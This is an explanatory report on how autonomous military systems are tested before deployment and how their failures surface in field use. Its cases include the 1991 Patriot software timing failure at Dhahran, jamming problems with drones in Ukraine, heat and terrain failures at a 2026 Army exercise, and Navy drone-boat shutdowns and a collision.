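# Field Feedback and Pre-Deployment Testing in Finding the Failures of Autonomous Military Systems

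## What are autonomous military systems, and how are they tested before use?

An autonomous military system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without continuous human control. Examples include drones that search an area by themselves, uncrewed boats, ground robots that carry supplies, and air defence systems that can fire at an incoming missile before a crew could react. Armed forces test these machines in simulators, in laboratories and on ranges before issuing them to units. Testing catches many faults, but others first appear in use, sometimes in combat. Much of the vocabulary in this field is American because the United States publishes its testing rules in some detail.

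Some of these machines carry weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon uses force only against targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person watches and can override. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the January 2023 directive and ordered a review every year.

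The same machine can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how its owners run it. The American arms company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks, which makes it semi-autonomous in practice. This flexibility means more work for testers. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises them to test a system with and without human involvement, to test the switch between the two, and to check what happens when the system needs a person to step in and nobody does.

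### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

Autonomy describes what people delegate to a machine. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one way for the machine to do the job, and machine learning is a branch of AI in which software extracts its own rules from examples. A system can be autonomous without machine learning. An older air defence system, for example, can compare the speed, height and course of an object on radar with limits set by its engineers, and fire when the object falls within them. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, could find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them. Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

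The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to pick out and attack targets with no radio link to an operator. The Harpy also finds and destroys targets, but an engineer would test the two very differently. The Harpy looks for radar emissions, and engineers can list their frequencies and patterns in advance. A truck's appearance from above varies too much with light and netting to be specified in the same way, so developers train a vision model on many labelled pictures.

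The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of autonomous military systems. It distinguishes conventional systems, whose decision rules engineers write by hand and testers can read, from trained models, which take their rules from patterns in their training data. A trained model's performance can depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate, and training the same model twice on the same data may produce models that behave differently.

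Most real machines use both kinds of software. In the Department of Defense guidebook's example of a driverless ground vehicle, a trained model interprets the camera video, a rule-based program plans the route, and another component combines their outputs to brake and steer. Testers try each part alone and then the whole vehicle, much as they test an aircraft's flight controls before and after installing them. They need to test the whole vehicle because some faults appear only when the parts work together. For example, a vision model may recognise a ditch correctly but send the result half a second too late for the vehicle to stop.

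### What counts as a failure

One example of an autonomous military system would be a small unarmed reconnaissance drone. A platoon marks an area on a map, and the drone flies there, searches it with a camera, picks out military vehicles with a trained vision model, reports their positions and returns, even if the radio link drops on the way.

A scout drone can fail by crashing, in which case the army loses the drone. It can also miss a tank, and a patrol may then drive into it. If it reports a farm tractor as a tank, the farmer could come under artillery fire. The drone may also refuse to take off because a sensor wrongly reports high wind, which matters much more if the platoon is about to be attacked than on a quiet day. The consequences vary even more for an armed system, which might attack a friendly aircraft or let a missile through by refusing to fire. Some refusals are correct, however.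 Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to break off an attack or ask the operator if it cannot keep the attack within the time and area its commander intended.

A single failure rate therefore leaves out important information, so testers of vision models use two measures instead. Precision is the share of the model's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it reports. Suppose testers park 100 military vehicles among civilian traffic, and the drone makes 90 reports, 81 of them correct. Its precision is 81/90, or 90%, and its recall is 81/100, or 81%. The developers then set the model to report vehicles it is less certain of, and it makes 120 reports, 93 of them correct. Recall rises to 93%, but precision falls to 77.5%. Missed vehicles drop from 19 to 7, while false reports triple from 9 to 27. The second setting is probably better if an analyst checks every picture,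 but it is much worse if guns fire on the coordinates as they arrive.

Testers need ground truth to calculate either figure. Ground truth is a record of what actually happened, made independently of the system's own report. In the example, the testers have it because they parked the vehicles and wrote down where. The drone's log lists 120 reports of vehicles but doesn't identify the 27 that were wrong.

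A failure mode is one distinct way a system can fail, with its own cause and conditions. For example, a drone might estimate its height by using a downward-facing camera to track the ground moving past. Over still water the camera finds nothing to track, so the drone descends into a lake. A cracked propeller could also make the drone crash, but that is a different failure mode, and fixing one does not fix the other.

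Exposure is the number of sorties, hours or engagements in which a failure could have occurred. If the drone has made 400 test flights, 30 of them over water and 6 of those over still water, the height fault has had 6 chances to appear. A test report of 400 flights without a crash over water would be accurate but almost useless for judging whether the drone has this fault.

A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, enemies, tasks and run times it meets in use, and how often each occurs. People tend to forget frequency, but it affects how reliable a system appears. Suppose a desert test range has one foggy morning a month, and a river valley has fog on most autumn mornings. Both places have fog, but a drone that gets lost in it will seem dependable on the range and often fail in the valley in autumn.

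### One drone through the stages of testing

Work on the imagined drone starts in simulation, where developers fly its software through an artificial landscape thousands of times. They control the wind, the light, the enemy's vehicles and exactly when the radio link fails, and they can repeat any run exactly. They can record anything, including what the software computed at each step, and they know the ground truth because the simulator placed every truck. Simulation is also the cheapest way to try conditions that are rare or too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to cover this use of simulation. However, the artificial world may not resemble the real one closely enough.

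Testers distinguish live, virtual and constructive simulation. Live simulation uses real people and equipment on real ground, virtual simulation puts real people at the controls of simulated equipment, and constructive simulation generates whole forces by computer. Testers can combine the three, for example by having a real drone over a range work with a pilot in a simulator against a simulated enemy battalion.

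The vision model is tested on stored pictures. Developers train it on one set, tune it on a second and measure it on a third, which they share with the testers. Under the manual, the testers also keep a fourth set that shares no pictures with the others. The developers never see this set, because they might otherwise tune the model to it without meaning to. It must include scenes unlike the training data, to show how the model copes with change.

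Engineers then test the hardware on a laboratory bench. They connect the drone's actual processor to the simulator, feed it artificial camera pictures, and have it send commands to real or simulated motors. They control the inputs, temperature and power supply, and record delays, voltages and overheating. This stage catches faults that don't appear on a large desktop computer. For example, developers usually have to compress the vision model to fit it onto a small processor, and the compressed version may be less accurate than the one that passed the picture tests.

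Developmental testing follows, with flights run first by the manufacturer and then by government testers to find faults and check the design against its specification. The team closes the airspace, chooses the day, sets out the targets and keeps a safety pilot ready to take over. It tries to change one thing at a time, for example by flying the same route at noon and at dusk, then at dusk with the satellite navigation signal blocked. Instruments on the ground track the drone's true position, while the drone records its sensor data and internal states, so that engineers can trace a wrong turn to the calculation that caused it. The tests might show that the drone finds 85% of uncovered trucks from 300 metres in daylight, but not yet whether a platoon can make use of that ability.

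Operational testing addresses that question. Typical soldiers, with the training that ordinary units will get, use the drone on realistic missions against other soldiers who hide, move and jam signals. The testers set the scenario and then mostly do not intervene. According to the manual, they should measure how often the system does its assigned task, how often it does something unintended, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle. They also study whether the soldiers can predict what the drone will do, whether they notice when it misbehaves, and how good the instructions are. A drone can meet its specification and still fail operational testing because a cold, tired operator cannot tell from the screen that it has lost its position. For major programmes, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent judge of operational tests, must approve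 the test plan in advance.

The last stage is acceptance, when inspectors check that the drones leaving the factory match the one that passed. They check the parts and software version, and briefly fly every drone or a sample. They also control the configuration and record serial numbers and defects. Acceptance catches manufacturing defects such as bad soldering, but not design flaws, which every drone in the batch will share.

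If the drone had been an autonomous weapon, senior Pentagon officials would have had to approve it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Directive 3000.09 exempts some types from these approvals, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided that they engage objects and not people. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, though the Department of Defense guidebook recommends its testing principles for every autonomous system. In practice, the stages also overlap. Software changes weekly while airframes change yearly, so a team may be testing a new version in the simulator while soldiers are still flying the old one, and some testing continues after the drone reaches its units.

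### Tests, exercises and field use

Field use is use by ordinary units in conditions the developer does not control, above all in combat. On a range, the testers decide where the targets stand and when testing stops, and they can repeat a flight if something odd happens. In combat, the enemy makes many of those decisions and changes them after seeing the drone operate. Directive 3000.09 calls for confidence that weapons will function against adversaries who adapt, and test teams recruit soldiers to play the enemy. But these soldiers can only copy or guess at an enemy's methods, and they stop adapting when the test ends.

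Large troop exercises fall between controlled tests and combat. Ordinary units take part, and their own commanders decide how to use the drone. It spends two weeks in the mud, among hundreds of other radios, operated by people with many other duties. These conditions are a fair test of batteries, training, repair and operation on crowded frequencies. But the opponents are colleagues, safety rules keep drones away from helicopters and crowds, and the organisers limit jamming because it would disturb civilian aircraft and telephones. Exercises also have umpires and tracking devices, so somebody usually knows roughly where everyone was, whereas combat units seldom have such reliable information.

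Some trials combine testing with field use. A company may take a new drone to the front and have hand-picked pilots fly it, with its own engineers on hand for repairs. The drone faces a real enemy, weather and jamming, but with the crew and maintenance of a test. The resulting success rate applies to experts in combat, and a conscript with two days of training may do much worse.

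## How did a fault seen in the field still cause the Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991?

On the evening of 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a warehouse outside Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that the US Army was using as a barracks. It killed 28 soldiers and injured about 100. A nearby battery of Patriots, the Army's air defence missiles, was running and in range, but a timing error in its software kept it from firing. The Army had known of the error for two weeks from data from Patriots in Israel and had already written a correction, but the correction did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

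The most detailed public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress. GAO staff interviewed the people who maintained the software, read the relevant parts of the program and repeated the key calculations. Army investigators were more cautious. They thought a software fault was the most likely explanation but said nobody would ever know for sure, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press story based on internal Army documents.

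### New targets and longer hours

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. They expected a battery, which had a radar, a control station and eight launchers, to spend only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. The Army later gave the system some ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles. Pedatzur (1992) told Congress in *The Israeli Experience Operating Patriot in the Gulf War* that, in automatic mode, the system could detect, classify and engage such a missile without operator intervention. Its software was conventional and used no trained model.

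Iraq fired the Al-Hussein, a Scud that it had modified to fly farther. *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Davis, 1992), gives its speed as 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missile that the Patriot's designers had in mind. The batteries also stayed in fixed positions to guard airfields, ports and cities, and some crews left them running for days. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, part of an official US Army history, says that a Scud's flight lasted about seven minutes and that a battery had perhaps one or two minutes to react once a satellite warning arrived.

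The Army adapted the Patriot's software as it learned about the Scud. Davis reports that the first changes took less than a week in August 1990, in time for the first batteries to leave for Saudi Arabia. Later changes raised the altitude at which Patriots intercepted Scuds and reduced the number of false targets. GAO counts six modifications by February 1991. Crews had to shut a battery down for at least one to two hours to install each one.

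### How the radar lost the missile

The Patriot's radar first searches a wide area of sky. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be next and marks out a small zone, called the range gate, around that point. It then processes only the echoes from inside the gate. An echo there confirms that the object is a Scud, and the system goes on tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the missile's echo.

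The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the radar last detected it. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the computer started, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of 0.1 repeat forever, as those of one third do in decimal. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits, so the program cut off the remaining digits.

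Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated how much time was lost. With 23 digits after the binary point, the stored value of 0.1 is too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about a millionth, so each tenth of a second on the clock was short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds. At 36,000 ticks an hour, the error grows to 0.0034 seconds after one hour and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, which matches GAO's figures.

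A slow clock alone should not have mattered much. Skeel points out that tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, so nearly all of the error cancels if the software converts both times in the same way. Suppose the radar sends two pulses one second apart after 100 hours, at 360,000 and 360,001 seconds. Both converted times are about 0.3433 seconds too small, but the interval between them is correct to within a millionth of a second. For a Scud flying at 2,000 metres per second, that error would misplace the range gate by about 2 millimetres.

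According to Skeel, an earlier improvement to the software stopped the errors from cancelling. While adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a routine that converted clock time more accurately, but they did not use it in all of the approximately half a dozen places where the program needed the conversion. The computer could then subtract an earlier time converted the old way from a later time converted the new way. In the example, 360,001 minus 359,999.6567 gives 1.3433 seconds instead of 1. The computer would calculate that the Scud had flown 2,687 metres when it had flown 2,000, and would place the gate 687 metres too far along its path.

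Skeel does not name his source for the incomplete change, and GAO does not mention it. But something like it must have happened, because an error that affected every time equally could not have moved the gate by hundreds of metres.

The times and distances in this table come from GAO. The percentages are extrapolated linearly from the 20% shift that the Israeli data showed after 8 hours.

| Hours since restart | Time error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as a percentage |
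|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

A shift of 20% in 8 hours is 2.5% an hour, or 50% after 20 hours. Army officials told GAO that the Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. This makes sense if the percentages refer to the depth of the gate, since a 50% shift puts a target that should be in the middle at the edge. The gate would then have been about 275 metres deep, and the shift after 100 hours would have been five times the limit. The shift was only 7 metres after one hour, so a test that restarted the computer every few hours would have revealed very little.

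Dividing GAO's shifts by the time errors gives a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the report's text gives 3,750 mph, or about 1,680 metres per second. The higher speed fits Davis's range for the Al-Hussein and the lower one fits his range for the Soviet missile, so GAO probably calculated the shifts for the right missile but quoted the speed of the wrong one. Even at 3,750 mph, the shift after 100 hours would have been about 575 metres, far outside the gate.

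### The two weeks before the attack

The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 February. Officials considered the Israeli experience atypical because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They nevertheless confirmed the loss of accuracy and quickly wrote a correction, which they released in a new software version on 16 February. However, GAO found that they had not used the data to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, a one-line calculation that gives 20 hours.

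On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a software change was on its way. It did not specify how many hours were too long. Officials told GAO they had thought more detail unnecessary because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* times the attack at 8:32 pm on 25 February. Alpha Battery, which protected Dhahran Air Base, had by then been running for over 100 hours, so its last restart was on the afternoon of 21 February or somewhat earlier, close to the day of the warning. Restarting it again at any time in the last 20 hours or so before the attack would have kept the Scud inside the range gate.

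Two other Scuds came towards Dhahran early on 23 February. If the battery had been running since the 21st, its range gate had probably already shifted too far to track them. But one missile was on a harmless course and the other broke up in flight, and the Department of Defense recorded no attempt to intercept either. The crew therefore had no failed engagement to alert them to the fault.

On the 25th a second battery was in range but out of action. Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, was watching a monitor in his bunker. The Seattle Times reported that he saw the Scud come within about 20 miles of the air base and could tell that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it. A missile flying at 2,000 metres per second covers that distance in 16 seconds.

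The two main accounts of these weeks differ in places. The Seattle Times reported that technicians had sent crews no alert, but GAO, writing six months later, gave the date and content of one. The newspaper also reported that the new software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, while GAO reported that it reached Dhahran on the 26th. Both dates may be right, in which case the correction was already in the country when the Scud hit.

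### Where the feedback broke down

American batteries in Saudi Arabia could not easily discover the shift themselves. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused portable ones because they feared the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown. They had reason to worry about shutdowns. On 16 February a Scud fell into the harbour at Al Jubayl, about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier, while the local battery was down for maintenance. Still, their refusal left the Army with very few detailed measurements. Israel did ask for recorders but, according to Pedatzur, received only two to four, too late to capture more than three of 17 engagements. Lewis and Postol, in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot During the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), put the total for the war at three recorded engagements out of roughly 47.

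The Project Office then relied on an assumption it could probably have checked. Davis describes another Army office telephoning units in the Gulf to collect the results of engagements, and that office's staff could also have asked how long each battery had been running.

Officials also seem to have taken the 20% shift for a modest loss of accuracy, when it was an early stage of a complete failure. According to an Army report quoted by The Seattle Times, they gave the correction no significance because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". That may well have been true, since a 20% shift still leaves the Scud inside the range gate, and a crew that restarts the system every few hours never sees a much larger shift. The data from Israel revealed the error before it caused a failure, which made the data valuable but also made the error easy to treat as minor.

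The vague warning was probably the most harmful mistake. A crew in Dhahran could not know whether "very long" meant ten hours or ten days. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. Restarting every 8 hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day, or 0.3% of the time. Crews had a reason to avoid even this, because a Scud might arrive during the restart. To accept that small risk, they needed to know that after 20 hours the battery would not track Scuds at all. An instruction to restart every 8 hours would have prevented the failure, and the Army could have sent it as soon as it confirmed the Israeli data, without waiting for new software.

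The software took another ten days to arrive after its release. Officials told GAO that the delay came from arranging air and ground transport in wartime. A crew would then have had to shut the battery down for an hour or two to install the new version, which would also have reset the clock. Faster transport could also have prevented the failure, but it was much harder to arrange than putting a number in a message.

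Another Patriot fault received a faster response in the same war. Al-Husseins tended to break up as they fell, and the Patriot's computer treated the pieces as separate missiles. On the night of 25 January, batteries in Israel launched 27 Patriots at seven Al-Husseins and, by Pedatzur's account, hit none of the warheads. Israeli experts, working with the US Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, were already filming the radar screens and met daily to study the previous night's engagements. According to Lewis and Postol, operators began choosing targets themselves the next day instead of leaving the choice to the computer. Pedatzur reports that this stopped the system from locking onto fragments, although the Patriots still missed the warheads. This failure was obvious to everyone, and the crews could change how they worked at once. The clock error was just as simple to remedy, but the crews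 could not see the error, and the people who understood it were in Alabama.

Even a correctly placed gate might not have saved the soldiers. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* found strong evidence of hits on only 9% of the Scud warheads that Patriots engaged. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that the Army had not collected enough performance data to determine the true figure. The timing error kept Alpha Battery from firing, but nobody knows how likely a shot was to succeed.

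### Finding the cause and repairing it

The first public explanations were wrong. According to the Department of Defense paper, a press briefing attributed the failure to launch partly to the path of debris from a disintegrating Scud, and a senior officer said the missile had been tumbling and so fell outside the limits within which the Patriot would attack. Reports that investigators blamed the computer appeared in May 1991. The Army published its findings in June but did not mention that a brief shutdown might have prevented the failure. That became public in August, when the Associated Press obtained internal documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

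The new software compensated for the time error, and GAO checked the correction by repeating the calculations for longer run times. By September 1991 the Army had also run an endurance test to see whether long operation caused any other problems. No Patriot unit had built-in recorders until December 1995, almost five years after the attack, according to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*.

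## Which failures have come to light only in field use?

GAO had inside access when it reconstructed the failure at Dhahran, but outsiders know much less about newer systems. Journalists have uncovered most of the known failures, often with help from anonymous sources, and the makers have then confirmed, disputed or explained them. Ukraine's armed forces treat the effectiveness of their weapons as a state secret.

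These failures have four main causes: the enemy, the climate and terrain, other machines working nearby, and the people who operate a system or share its airspace. Fewer of them first appeared in combat than one would think from the headlines, and several came up in exercises or tests. For most of the others, nobody outside the company or armed force involved can tell whether a good test would have caught the fault.

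### Jamming in Ukraine

A small drone usually works out its position from satellite signals and exchanges commands and video with its operator over a radio link. A jammer drowns out either signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Without the satellite signals, the drone has to estimate its position from its own sensors, and small errors add up. If a crosswind pushes it sideways by one metre per second more than its software assumes, it will be 600 metres off course after ten minutes.

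Anduril's Ghost is a reconnaissance drone that looks like a small helicopter. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025), the company sent about 40 of them to Ukraine early in the war that began in 2022. Four people told Reuters that the drones performed badly under Russian jamming and frustrated the soldiers who used them. One person with direct knowledge said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt a flight plan. All of these sources were anonymous.

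Anduril has since confirmed the main point. Its spokesperson, Shannon Prior, told Reuters that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the start of the war. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company went further in a blog post, acknowledging that both the Ghost and the Altius had struggled and saying that jamming had cut the hit rate of many drones to between 10 and 15 percent. That figure seems to describe drones in Ukraine generally, not Anduril's in particular.

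The company then redesigned the Ghost. At a London arms fair in 2023, it showed the Ghost X, which had two batteries and could work without satellite navigation (Torp-Petersen and Parakala, *DSEI 2023*). Prior told Reuters that the new model reached the front in December 2023 and proved that Anduril had dealt with the earlier problems. According to Chomsky, the company claims that the Ghost X also met new standards in the US government's own jamming tests. If so, government testers checked the repair of a weakness that soldiers had found.

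It is unclear how Anduril tested the first Ghosts against jamming. According to Sourcery's *Full Anduril R&D Tour*, the company has laboratories where engineers try to make equipment fail with salt water, vibration, temperature cycles and jamming, but that does not establish what it did before 2022. A strong jammer on a range would probably have shown that the drone lost its way without satellites. Testers would have found it much harder to reproduce the variety of jammers along the front, or an enemy who kept changing them. Soldiers in Ukraine may well have been the first to see the problem, but that does not show that testing could not have found it.

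The Altius is harder to judge. Anduril sent about 100 of the drones to Ukraine in 2023, two people told Reuters, and Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024. Keegan writes in *WSJ* that, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), the drones were vulnerable to Russian jamming and Ukraine took them off the battlefield.

Yet in March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more Altius drones to Ukraine, this time for use in the Black Sea. The British Defence Ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had "expressed their satisfaction with them". Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the same month that the Altius had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Both accounts could be true, since the navy and the security service may have had different targets and faced different jamming, and the drones delivered in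 2025 may have had newer software. Launch and hit counts for each group of users would settle the matter, but neither Ukraine nor Anduril gave Reuters any.

Reuters also found that Western drone makers in general had made little difference at the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, said in November 2024 that Ukrainian companies had made 96% of the one million drones deployed that year. The small Western share is weak evidence about reliability, because a Western drone could resist jamming better than a Ukrainian one and still be too expensive to be worth buying. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in early 2024 that both armies often did without protection against jamming because it would make their drones too expensive. They preferred to buy large numbers and accept that many would not get through.

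### A target lock that disappeared

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. In autumn 2023, Russia's Lancet loitering munition appeared to have this ability. Its videos began to show a box that followed the target and the words "target locked", which suggested that onboard software was recognising objects.

In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that the box and the message had been missing from videos for about two weeks. He concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it. Three specialists consulted for Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* found his analysis plausible: Pettyjohn; Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory; and Sam Bendett of the research organisation CNA. Kott doubted, however, that anyone could confirm it independently.

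If Hambling was right, this is a rare example of an army withdrawing target-recognition software after using it in war. But the evidence is indirect. Russia may have changed what the operator's screen displays, or edited the videos before publishing them. It is also uncertain what the software originally did, since a box on a screen could guide the drone or just help the operator see the target.

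The cause of any failure is also unknown. Decoys may have been responsible, since Ukrainian ones regularly fooled Russian drone operators and, according to Breaking Defense, vision software is even easier to deceive. A developer could test for that with copies of the decoys, but only after learning what they looked like. Or the small computer on the drone, which carried up to three kilograms of explosive, may have been too weak. Russia kept pursuing the idea and deployed the V2U a year later.

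### Heat, wind and hills at Fort Irwin

American soldiers had serious trouble with the weather at Project Convergence-Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert, even though weather should be easier to test for than an enemy because it does not adapt to a drone. The exercise ran from 20 to 29 July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). About 9,700 troops tried out drones, command software and other new equipment in a mock war against the Blackhorse regiment, which plays the enemy at the base.

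A Wall Street Journal report brought the problems to wide attention in October 2026. ifeng's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the report, says the temperature approached 110°F (about 43°C). Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas.

One of the drones was Anduril's Bolt-M, which weighs between 6 and 8 kilograms and explodes when an operator orders it to attack. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett needed it to stay in the air and search for targets, but the heat forced it down. He had told a reporter for DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), who spent four days at the exercise, that the drone was more likely to overheat the longer it stayed up, so he had to keep it moving. Anduril's staff had given soldiers a "cheat sheet" on what to do when the drone overheated.

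Anduril acknowledged the overheating. A spokesperson said the company had already tested the drone in heat and cold, and had made performance in extreme conditions a priority after hearing from the soldiers. Anduril told DefenseScoop it was speeding up changes to procedures, software and cooling.

Earlier testing had therefore covered heat but missed the fault that soldiers found. It is hard to know why, because Anduril gave no temperatures or flight times in its reported replies. The tests may have covered each condition separately. A drone might pass a test in a hot chamber but fail when it starts from a sunlit rock, hovers with little air flowing past it, and runs its camera and radio for the whole flight. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, one of the exercise's senior commanders, described soldiers trying to start electronics that had been sitting on burning-hot rocks at 109°F.

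Heat stopped some machines, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, who commanded the scouts, told DefenseScoop that the Perimeter 8, a water-cooled hybrid-electric drone, worked day and night. Its designers presumably accepted extra weight and complexity to achieve this.

The hills caused a different failure. Small drones use radio frequencies that work best with a clear line between the antenna and the aircraft, so a drone that flies behind a ridge can lose contact with its operator. The scouts had trained on the flat plains of Colorado, where this seldom happened. At Fort Irwin they sometimes had to carry an antenna up a hill to restore the link, which Specialist Christopher Frank admitted could reveal their position. Bennett said a gust of wind could drive his drone into a hillside. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), another summary of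 the American reports, adds that digital maps of the terrain were not always available.

Opponents also jammed the drones during training at Fort Irwin. The video became unreliable until soldiers flew the drones higher, out of the jammers' reach. But a real enemy could respond with stronger jammers or shoot at the higher drones.

Some reported failures were not clearly faults in the machines. One operator waited for a dead battery to charge and then took another ten minutes to launch a drone made by Theiss UAV Solutions, while Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of similar size in under a minute. The company's founder, Shawn Theiss, said his drones usually take off within three minutes and suggested that the operator may have lacked training or that another company's communications equipment had failed. He also said the drones at the exercise were more than three years old, so their batteries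 may have degraded.

Teledyne FLIR had a similar dispute over its Rogue 1. Corporal Emiliano Lopez reported that the drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second delay. A company spokesperson called the delay "suspect" and said the soldiers had received very little training. The Army had kept manufacturers out of the training area to see how units managed without them. This made the exercise more realistic, but no engineer was there to determine whether a problem came from the drone or from the operator's inexperience.

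Total flying time turned out to depend on how many batteries soldiers could carry. On the first day, a team of scouts tried to take a Neros Archer drone, its case and 11 batteries to an observation post. The climb exhausted them, and they settled on two batteries, which cut their total flying time by more than 80%. A laboratory test of how long one battery lasts would not have revealed this limit.

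The exercise revealed little about autonomy itself because it gave the decision-making software few chances to fail. According to ifeng, soldiers used neither full autonomy nor help from AI, and they flew for at most half the drones' maximum endurance to save batteries and avoid losing aircraft. DefenseScoop reports that some drones could automatically follow a target or return after losing the link, but soldiers identified targets by looking at the video. The failures were mostly in cooling, batteries and radios. An autonomous drone depends on these as much as any other drone does, since it cannot be used to search for tanks after it has landed to cool down.

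The exercise also did not show that ordinary tests would have missed these faults. The Mojave's July heat is predictable, and Fort Irwin's ridges are mapped. Alex Miller, the chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said one purpose of the exercise was to check the claims of companies that had approached the Army. On that view, the exercise was itself a test, and it found the faults before the Army had issued most of this equipment widely. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which focused on the new command software, told DefenseScoop in August that it was still working on its results.

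Soldiers elsewhere have reported similar surprises. Command Sergeant Major Shaun Curry of the 25th Infantry Division said that some drones tested in other places "did not last" in Hawaii, where the temperature reached 100°F and the air was salty, according to Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific*. Curry did not name the models, so nobody can compare their earlier tests with conditions in Hawaii. His remark does show that "tested in heat" is too vague to rely on, because dry desert heat and hot, salty air strain a machine in different ways. Cold causes trouble too, and DroneXL (2025) describes sergeants warming weak batteries with the exhaust from their vehicles.

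### Drone boats that stopped and collided

Other failures appear when many machines work together. In a US Navy test in May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Lattice, Anduril's control software, shut down and became a hazard to other vessels, Keegan reports. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* explains that the boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions. According to Chomsky, Anduril blamed a software fault. Crews towed the boats to shore, and testing resumed after the company fixed the fault.

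Luckey argued that a boat that stops after receiving a faulty command has behaved correctly, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). This is reasonable for one boat in open water, since a stopped boat is usually less dangerous than one speeding in the wrong direction. But a dozen stopped boats among other vessels are obstacles, and in a war they would be easy targets.

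The number of boats also suggests a shared cause. If each boat had an independent 1% chance of stopping during the test, the chance of 12 particular boats all stopping would be 0.01¹², or one in a trillion trillion. Boats that run the same software and receive the same command do not fail independently. A developer could test one boat for months and correctly find it dependable without learning that a single bad command could stop the whole group.

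A more violent failure followed in July. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

Reuters obtained videos of the collision, so there is little doubt that it happened, but the cause is less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

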